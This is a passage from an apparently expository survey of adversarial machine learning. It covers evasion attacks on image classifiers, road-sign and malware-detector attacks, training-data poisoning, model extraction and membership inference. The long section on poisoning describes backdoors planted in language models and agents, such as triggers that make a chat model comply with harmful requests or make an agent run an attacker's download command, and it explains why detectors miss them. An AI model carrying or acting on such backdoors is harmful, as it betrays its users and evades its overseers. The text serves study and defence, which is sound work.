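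In practice the comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same photograph, and a blurred picture or a face with common features may resemble many templates at once. Suppose one photograph in ten has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other nine never match falsely. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but only about 10% of searches produce any false match, and each of those produces about ten on average. If the database contains the person's relatives, or mostly people of the same age, sex and ancestry, the false match rate may be well above the published average, making a false match more likely. The 63% figure illustrates how small risks add up, but it isn't a prediction for a real database.

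The average false match rate also doesn't account for an attacker's ability to choose. He can look for a victim who resembles him, or for an input that matches many people. The rate is measured by comparing different people who aren't trying to fool the system, so it doesn't show how often the system would accept a good mask of an enrolled person.

Masks are a problem because a face isn't secret. Anyone can photograph it in the street or copy it from a social media page. A bank can also replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't replace a customer's face. Some systems store a transformed template that the operator can cancel and replace, which limits the damage from a stolen database but doesn't protect against photographs. A biometric system must therefore assume that an attacker may have a copy of the trait, and its security against masks depends on how well it detects fakes.

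## Experiments that alter the inputs of a classifier

Theory does not settle how robust practical classifiers are, so researchers attack them and count the errors. They first fix how much the attacker may change an input and what the attacker knows about the classifier. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. Each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The attacker knows all the classifier's parameters and may change each number by at most 8/255 of its range, which is about 3%, or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack.

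A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. If it is 60%, the attack failed on 60% of the images, but a better attack might succeed on some of them. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guaranteed minimum.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient sign step moves every number once, by the full amount allowed, although real networks bend along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. In the notation of the previous section, the version that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe is

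ηₜ = proj(ηₜ₋₁ + α·sign(∇J))

where ηₜ is the total change after t steps, α is the step size and "proj" brings the change back within the limit. With a limit of 8/255 and α = 2/255, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker adds a random change to the image, within the limit.
2. He calculates the gradient of the classifier's cost.
3. He moves every number by 2/255 in the direction that increases the cost.
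4. If a number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, he moves it back to exactly 8/255 away. This is the projection.
5. He repeats steps 2 to 4, typically between 10 and 100 times.

Suppose the red value of one pixel is already 7/255 above the original and the gradient still points upwards. Step 3 raises the difference to 9/255, and step 4 reduces it to 8/255. If the gradient changes sign a few iterations later because the other pixels have changed, the value comes down again, a correction that a single large step can't make.

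PGD can still get stuck, so its result depends on how well the attacker runs it. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Their example classifier, trained to resist attacks, labels 92% of the images correctly when they are unaltered, 58% under ordinary PGD and 52% under two refined versions.

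Those two versions belong to AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) explains that researchers combine several attacks because a model trained against one can overfit to it and remain weak against others. Current papers therefore report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests its defence against the single gradient sign step, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, another gradient-based attack and AutoAttack.

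### Attackers who see only the outputs

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient, but he may be able to estimate it. If a service reports its confidence, such as "cat, 91%", he can alter the picture slightly, send it again and see whether the confidence falls. After enough comparisons, he knows roughly how to change the picture to lower the confidence. Testing each pixel value separately would take thousands of queries for every step, even on a small CIFAR-10 image, so some methods change many values at once in random directions.

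When a service returns only a label, an attacker can start with a different picture that already gets the wrong label and gradually make it more like the original picture, keeping only the changes that leave the label wrong. The result looks like the original but lies just across the boundary between the classes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

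A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full white-box knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. Some researchers train the substitute on the target's answers, which is a form of model extraction. Others attack several public models at once, hoping that examples that fool all of them will also fool the target. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that attributes success to the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and these patterns also worked across network designs.

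### Defences that only hid the gradient

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several published defences had made the gradient harder to use without making the classifier much more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The measured robust accuracy is therefore high, although many inputs within the limit may still fool the classifier.

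They ran the defence as designed but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For rounding, the approximation could be the unrounded value. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but PGD can still work if the direction is right often enough. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the technique bypassed several defences that relied on masking gradients.

This was an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner also got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 more defences with attacks designed for each. The late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard illustrates how wrong the original tests could be. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 had clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

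AutoAttack is not adaptive, so the leaderboard restricts which defences it accepts. Croce and colleagues require a defence to have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while it classifies. They exclude other defences because those without concrete provable guarantees often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules make the scores easier to compare, but a high score shows only that a defence of a fairly simple type resisted a standard attack.

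Even AutoAttack can overstate a defence's robustness. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, reproduces a 2024 copy of the leaderboard in which a defence from 2021 has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 71.28%. When evaluators tried adversarial examples made for the older model on which the defence was built, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as examples borrowed from another model, so one that does worse is probably weak.

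### Adversarial training

The defence that has best survived such tests is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea, and Madry and colleagues developed it with PGD. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over η of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

where the average runs over the training examples and η stays within the limit. The inner part is the attacker's problem, to find the change that raises the cost most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the model now learns from the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. With ten attack steps, a training iteration costs nine times as much as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

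Defences have greatly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model reached a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best model in late 2020 reached 65.87%. The highest figure in the model collection's own tables is 73.71%, from a network trained on 300 million synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. Attacks that change each pixel by 3% therefore still defeat the best listed defence on about a quarter of these small images.

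Papers on adversarial training usually don't report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated how much accuracy adversarial training lost for nearly all of the leaderboard's 186 robust models. The table shows the averages of these estimates beside the best results that Croce and colleagues list.

| Images and limit on the change | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost by robust models |
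|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), max norm 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.52 points |

The average loss in the first row means roughly 12 or 13 errors per 100 ordinary images instead of 5. If nobody attacks the system, the change only makes it worse. The loss fits the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues derived, although it could also come from imperfect training.

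Bunzel's averages are rough. About half the models had no published figure for the same architecture trained normally, so Bunzel used a related one. Bunzel also takes 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of one common CIFAR-10 network, whereas Croce and colleagues list 94.78% for the same design. Bunzel names a different network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but their table gives it only 73.10%. A difference of a point or two between models therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

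Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier was right 74.4% of the time, while the adversarially trained ones were right only 22.0% to 38.8% of the time. The researchers add that adversarial training helps on average across many types of image corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case for it.

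Larger models and more data probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some no longer matched their labels. An image of a horse may stop looking like a horse when its pixels are each altered by 8/255. It then no longer meets the formal definition of an adversarial example, but the test still counts it as the classifier's error.

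A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, though 74% is still well below human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest training run, so it is very uncertain, but their conclusion that the field needs better methods seems safe.

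### Altered road signs and commercial cars

The attacks described so far change a digital file. To fool a car, an attacker has to change something in the street, and the change must work at different distances and angles and in different light. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) designed patterns to survive such variation and applied them to road signs as black and white stickers. The stickers fooled a road-sign classifier in various physical environments, and stop signs misread as speed limit signs became one of the best-known examples in the field. The general method is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views so that it doesn't depend on any single one.

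An attack that works on a classifier in a laboratory may not work on one in a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed signs that misled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Success against one product is only weak evidence that others are vulnerable.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign, and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Because the manufacturers keep their sign-detection models secret, the researchers used two public ones to design the stickers and relied on the stickers also working against the cars. They drove past stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph, on the roof of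 a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two public models, this made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time. With stickers, the attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two combinations succeeded in every run, both with stop signs and the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

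Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the hidden sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If they work with a probability of 90% at each of ten independent moments, the probability that they work at all ten is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the car needs to detect the sign only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box knowledge.

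But memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Part of the explanation is probably that the attacks transferred poorly from the public models to the manufacturers' own.

The study is good evidence that published success rates don't carry over to products. It is weaker evidence that the products are safe, because it covered low speeds, good light and attackers who had no chance to refine their stickers on the target. An attacker who owns the same car could test many versions of a sticker. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all the sales of five brands after testing one model from each of four.

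### Malware and phishing detectors that an altered file must evade

Malware detectors also use classifiers, and attackers have an obvious reason to evade them. However, the altered file must still work. Randomly changing a program's bytes will probably make it crash, whereas a photograph remains recognizable after slight changes to 3,072 numbers.

Most detectors first convert a file or a stream of network traffic into features, such as the permissions an app requests or the number of packets in a connection. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradient to calculate which change in the features would make the input look harmless. But there may be no real file or traffic that has those features and still does what the attacker needs. For example, a traffic detector might use the total number of bytes, the number of packets and the average packet size. The calculated change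 may lower the average while leaving the other two unchanged, which is arithmetically impossible.

Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to keep altered inputs valid when their features depend on one another. FENCE, a framework for attacking detectors of malicious domains and network traffic, builds these dependencies into the gradient search. Sheatsley and colleagues instead learned the constraints from data and applied them to attacks on intrusion and phishing detectors. Both groups found that attacks designed for images produce impossible inputs when applied directly to such data. Pierazzi and colleagues worked with whole Android apps rather than only lists of their features, and constructed malware that evaded detection and was still a feasible program.

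The attacker must keep the file working, which makes the attack harder but doesn't limit the size of the change. The new file doesn't have to resemble the old one, and a malware author can often add harmless material without altering the damaging part. Robust accuracy within a small norm is therefore a very poor measure of how well a malware detector resists attack.

Some of the tested detectors were commercial products. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported evasion of a deep-learning detector for traffic between malware and its controllers. Researchers found a universal method of evading Cylance's malware detector. They also trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to attack the real filter. Vassilev and colleagues class all of these as demonstrations by researchers that didn't lead to attacks in the wild. Phishing pages seen in the field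 mostly rely on cruder tricks such as cropping and blurring.

### From a stated limit to a real attacker

A single successful evasion experiment proves that a weakness exists under its stated limit. A bank or carmaker can't infer from it how likely an attack is, because the researcher supplies the motive, the patience and often the access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against a real adversary as one reason for such tests, and says that the harm depends on the details of the application. Another reason it gives is to measure progress in machine learning, since small changes that hardly trouble people can reduce an otherwise excellent model to guessing. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard is much better for measuring progress than for testing defence against real adversaries, who don't have to keep within its limit of 8/255.

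The limit at least lets different groups compare their results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research is losing even this advantage as it moves from classifiers to large language models. With an image classifier, the attacker wants a wrong label, the permitted changes are clear, and PGD can search them efficiently. With a chatbot, the attacker may want a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition, and any text may count as an attack. Gradients are also less useful because text consists of separate tokens, which an attacker can't change by 2/255. Human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do.

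Measuring the result is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes and an attacker may also fool it. A developer may update a hosted model without notice, making the experiment impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues point out that the field hasn't solved even the small-change problem after a decade of work, and warn that another decade on these harder problems may bring no meaningful progress.

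The contrast is a little too sharp. Image tests are clear largely because they set an artificial limit on the size of the change, and even within that limit some altered pictures no longer fit their original label. Researchers working on road signs and malware had already dropped the limit, and they could still tell whether a car displayed the sign or a program ran. Some attacks on language models have equally clear outcomes, such as whether an assistant sent an email that its user never asked for. Rando and colleagues' argument is strongest where success depends on someone's judgement of what counts as harm.

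## Experiments on training data, model theft and data leakage

An attacker who evades a classifier has to alter every input he wants it to misclassify. If he can place examples in the training data instead, he may only have to do so once, because the trained model retains their effect. A model's outputs can also leak information about its parameters and training records, because they depend on both.

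### How poisoned examples change a model

Training fits a model to its examples, whether they are genuine or planted by an attacker. Suppose a simple spam filter has learned from 5,000 wanted and 5,000 junk messages. It compares how often each word occurs in the two sets and multiplies the ratios for the words in a new message. If "prize" is ten times as common in junk and "winner" is five times as common, the odds that a message with both words is junk are 50 to 1.

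In backdoor poisoning, the attacker gets 60 messages containing the made-up word "zq7" into the wanted pile. No junk message contains the word, and the filter adds one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so "zq7" counts about 60 to 1 in favour of wanted mail. If the attacker adds "zq7" to his prize message, the odds become 60 to 50 in favour of wanted mail, and the message gets through. The filter treats all other mail almost exactly as before.

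In targeted poisoning, the attacker might put several copies of one fake invoice into the wanted pile, so that the filter later accepts that invoice without a trigger. In availability poisoning, he sends thousands of junk messages full of words such as "meeting" and "thanks". Users correctly mark them as junk, and the filter starts to block ordinary mail. Vassilev and colleagues attribute such an attack to Nelson and colleagues. They note that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy checks. The other two kinds are harder to notice because they affect few inputs.

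The same methods work on images. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to one they had chosen. The classifier learned to give that label to any picture with the patch. Wenger and colleagues later poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers, which an attacker can wear in front of the camera.

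For language models, general damage depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with and without poison and compared their perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and C and a are fitted numbers. They proved that a would normally be 2 if the training problem were mathematically smooth, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. In any case, an attacker who wants to spoil a large model in this way needs a substantial share of its data. A backdoor may need far less.

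### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

Developers can't check billions of web pages by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to exploit this and examined them on ten popular datasets. Some datasets are published only as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and show different content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Others use copies of sites such as Wikipedia taken at set times, so an attacker can edit an article just before the copy is taken, leaving moderators too little time to reverse the change.

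Vassilev and colleagues conclude from this work that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. The 2023 researchers estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common dataset for language models. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

Each attack has a fairly simple defence. The publisher can list each address with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and the downloader can reject any page that doesn't match. The researchers supplied code for such checks to the most popular download tool. Whoever copies the site can counter last-minute edits by visiting articles in random order or by waiting until moderators have had time to reverse bad changes.

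A hash doesn't help if the page already contained the poison when the publisher recorded it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this possibility for public comment sections. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced comments in saved web pages with their own text and ran the usual extraction and filtering tools. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for form, language and quality. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

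0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. He would need only about 6,300, or 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), if he first looked for pages with comment sections and all of them accepted his posts. Online adverts wouldn't work, because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

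Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Larger models received proportionally more clean text. With three runs per setting and some variations in the amount of data, they trained 72 models.

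They chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and random tokens. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

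The spam filter suggests why the share may matter so little. However many clean messages there are, they don't contain "zq7", so they provide no evidence against the attacker's 60 examples. A language model is far more complicated than a word counter, and training on clean text can also make it forget a backdoor. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, a model switched from English to German after a trigger, and this backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

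They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining (the initial training on web text) survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Anthropic limited the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a much larger commercial model.

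*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) supports this objection. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, aiming to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. They then gave models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters clean training as command-line agents. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any folder path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

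With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the folder trigger made the 4-billion-parameter model run the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tasks, and in about half of all individual attempts. The rare string made it run the command at least once on only 10.5% of tasks. The poison worked best when it stated the rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation. When the documents were sample conversations instead, the 92.7% rate fell to 3.2%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so ability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

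But 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once on 1.4% of tasks. Hu and colleagues also tested five settings with 250 documents, once each, and no model ran the command in any of them. This means 250 isn't a general threshold, but it doesn't refute the gibberish result, because both the behaviour and the later training were different. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since two researchers, Rando and Carlini, worked on both.

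*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that in fine-tuning, the size of the training set and the poisoned share both matter, and that adding clean examples can even strengthen the effect of the poisoning. In one small model, 15,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but about 50,000 did have one. When the size of the training set was fixed, the planted behaviour became more frequent and then less so as the poisoned share grew. With few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the behaviour again. So in some experiments the number of poisoned examples predicts the result better than their share does, but it doesn't determine the result by itself.

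It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then trained the models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, but a model with 709 million kept under 15%. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command rather than a mild preference. The models trained in both studies were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

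### Filtering data and scanning for backdoors

A developer can try to remove poisoned data before training. One of the oldest methods leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when it is added. This can stop availability poisoning, but it can miss a good backdoor, which doesn't lower accuracy. Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that these methods work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data than when the attack is stealthy.

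How well filters work also depends on what the poison looks like. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text with a language model, which some developers do to improve its quality, removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. The prose documents of Hu and colleagues would likewise be hard to filter because they look like ordinary technical text. A few surviving documents may be enough for an attack to work, so a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned ones.

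Provenance records show where each document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. With them, the developer doesn't have to recognise poison to prefer trusted sources and, if one turns out to be bad, find out which models were trained on it. But the records can't show that an anonymous comment is honest, and leaving out all anonymous text would remove much of the web.

Some defences provably limit the effect of poisoned data. In one, the developer splits the data into separate subsets, trains one model on each, and chooses the answer with the most votes. Each poisoned example enters only one subset, so it can change at most one vote. With 1,000 models and 250 poisoned examples, the poisoning cannot overturn an answer that leads by more than 500 votes, because each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two. However, each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which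 makes the method impractical for a large language model.

After training, a developer can scan the model itself for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a method by Wang and colleagues for image classifiers, searches for a pattern that reliably causes images to be assigned to one class, since such a pattern may be a planted trigger. Another method trains a detector on thousands of clean and poisoned models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most scans were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and triggers that depend on the content of the input can defeat them. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors are even harder to scan for.

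For agents, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what the model can do. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent has to issue a command, and a program outside the model can block it, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person. This can make the backdoor harmless, even though it remains in the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction needs no access to the training process. Suppose a service uses a linear classifier with n input features and returns its exact score, w·x + b. An attacker can learn b by sending an input of all zeros. The attacker can then find one weight by sending an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and subtracting b from the score. Repeating this for each feature recovers the whole model in a total of n + 1 queries.

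Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first such attacks on online services. Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible in general and that finding a different network with the same behaviour is NP-hard. The second result means that probably no efficient method works in every case. However, these results don't protect every part of every model.

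Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary freely. With three tokens and h = 2, for example, each set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Two sets are usually enough to find the plane, and further sets add no new direction. In a real model, an attacker can collect more than h sets of scores and learn h by counting the independent directions in them. The h-dimensional equivalent of the plane also determines the matrix, except for the choice of coordinates.

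Carlini and colleagues found that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering that model's final projection matrix would cost under $2,000. Their attack was the first to extract precise parameters of this kind from commercial language models. But the matrix is only one layer, and recovering it falls far short of copying the model because the earlier layers do most of the processing.

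Such attacks depend on detailed numerical answers. A provider can make the attacks harder by withholding token probabilities or restricting "logit bias", a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Some customers use these functions for legitimate purposes and would lose them.

Copying a model's behaviour is a different task, in which the attacker trains his own model on the target's answers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that developers also use this method legitimately, under the name distillation, to transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one. The attacker's copy has different parameters from the original, and it may do well on the questions it was trained on but badly on others. It may still be good enough for a rival who wants a cheap alternative, or for an attacker preparing a transfer attack.

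Withholding probabilities doesn't stop this kind of copying, because the attacker can train the copy on the answers alone. A provider can limit queries, but if each account allows 10,000 a day, an attacker who needs a million can use 100 accounts for a day or one account for 100 days. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

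### Finding out what a model learned from

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but even that can do harm. If a medical model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is unusually low. This works because training reduces errors on the training examples.

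Some records are easy for any model, though. In a stronger attack called LiRA, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and compares the target model's score with both groups. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 5 with the record and 3 without it. A target score of 5 is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data. The attacker needs data similar to the original training set and enough computing power to train many models.

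*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled LiRA to language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member of the training data higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

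An AUC of 0.7 doesn't give the error rate at a particular threshold, but we can estimate it roughly. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members finds about 6% of members. Among 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, the attacker would correctly identify about six and wrongly flag 99. Real scores may have a different distribution, and unusual records may be much easier to identify than the average. Even so, membership inference looks like a weak method for searching a large collection of ordinary text, though commercial models are much larger than those Hayes and colleagues tested.

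Training-data extraction can do more damage because the attacker obtains the text itself. The attacker gives a language model the beginning of a passage, lets it continue, and uses membership inference to pick out the continuations that the model probably memorised. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that extracted email addresses, phone numbers and fragments of New York Times articles. Certain models output email addresses at rates above 8%, though sometimes with the wrong owner. Extraction works better if the attacker already knows part of the text, and larger models tend to reproduce more of it word for word.

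Training a model not to memorise its data can make it less accurate. Feldman proved that, in some settings, a model must memorise the labels of training examples to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. The model may have only one example of a rare case to learn from, and rare records are often the most private.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

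P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the result can reveal about the record. The number δ allows a small probability of a larger leak. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the parameters in one step and then adds random noise.

If δ is 0 and an attacker initially thinks a record has a 50% chance of being in the data, the result can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula alone guarantees almost nothing. The actual protection may be much better, because the formula covers the worst case. Developers can test the actual protection by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the data and trying to detect them in the model's output.

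The noise usually makes the model less accurate, so developers often choose a large ε, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker for groups of records, because the limit for k records together is kε. An address that appears in 100 documents therefore has much less protection than one that appears once. The same rule applies to poisoning. With ε = 0.01, a single poisoned document can change the probability of any result by at most about 1%, but 250 of them can multiply it by up to e^2.5, or about 12. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the records and not the model.

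### Access and repair compared with conventional attacks

In a conventional supply-chain compromise, an attacker adds malicious code to software that the victim installs. He usually has to break into the supplier's systems, steal a developer's password or win the trust of a project's maintainers. An attacker who poisons web data may only need to post comments or buy a domain, but he can't choose which documents the model's developer keeps, and he may have to wait months for a new model. An attacker who supplies a finished model with a backdoor is closer to a conventional attacker, and the victim's fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor.

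Repairing a poisoned model is also different from removing malicious software. A company that finds a malicious software package can delete it and install a clean version, though it must also check for stolen passwords and anything else the code left behind. Deleting a poisoned document from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer may have to retrain the model from scratch or from a version saved before the poisoning. Further training on clean data takes less computation but may not remove the backdoor.

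An attacker can extract training data by querying a model, without the read access needed to copy a customer database. However, he gets fragments that he can't be sure are true, rather than complete records with the right names attached. In both cases, deleting a record doesn't recover copies already taken. A database owner can prevent further leaks by removing the record or fixing the security flaw, but a model can still output a record after the developer has deleted it from the training data.

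Machine unlearning is meant to solve this problem. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record, which is reliable but takes a lot of computation. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters to reduce the record's influence, but Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that recovered supposedly unlearned data. Neither method changes copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

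## Experiments on language models and agents

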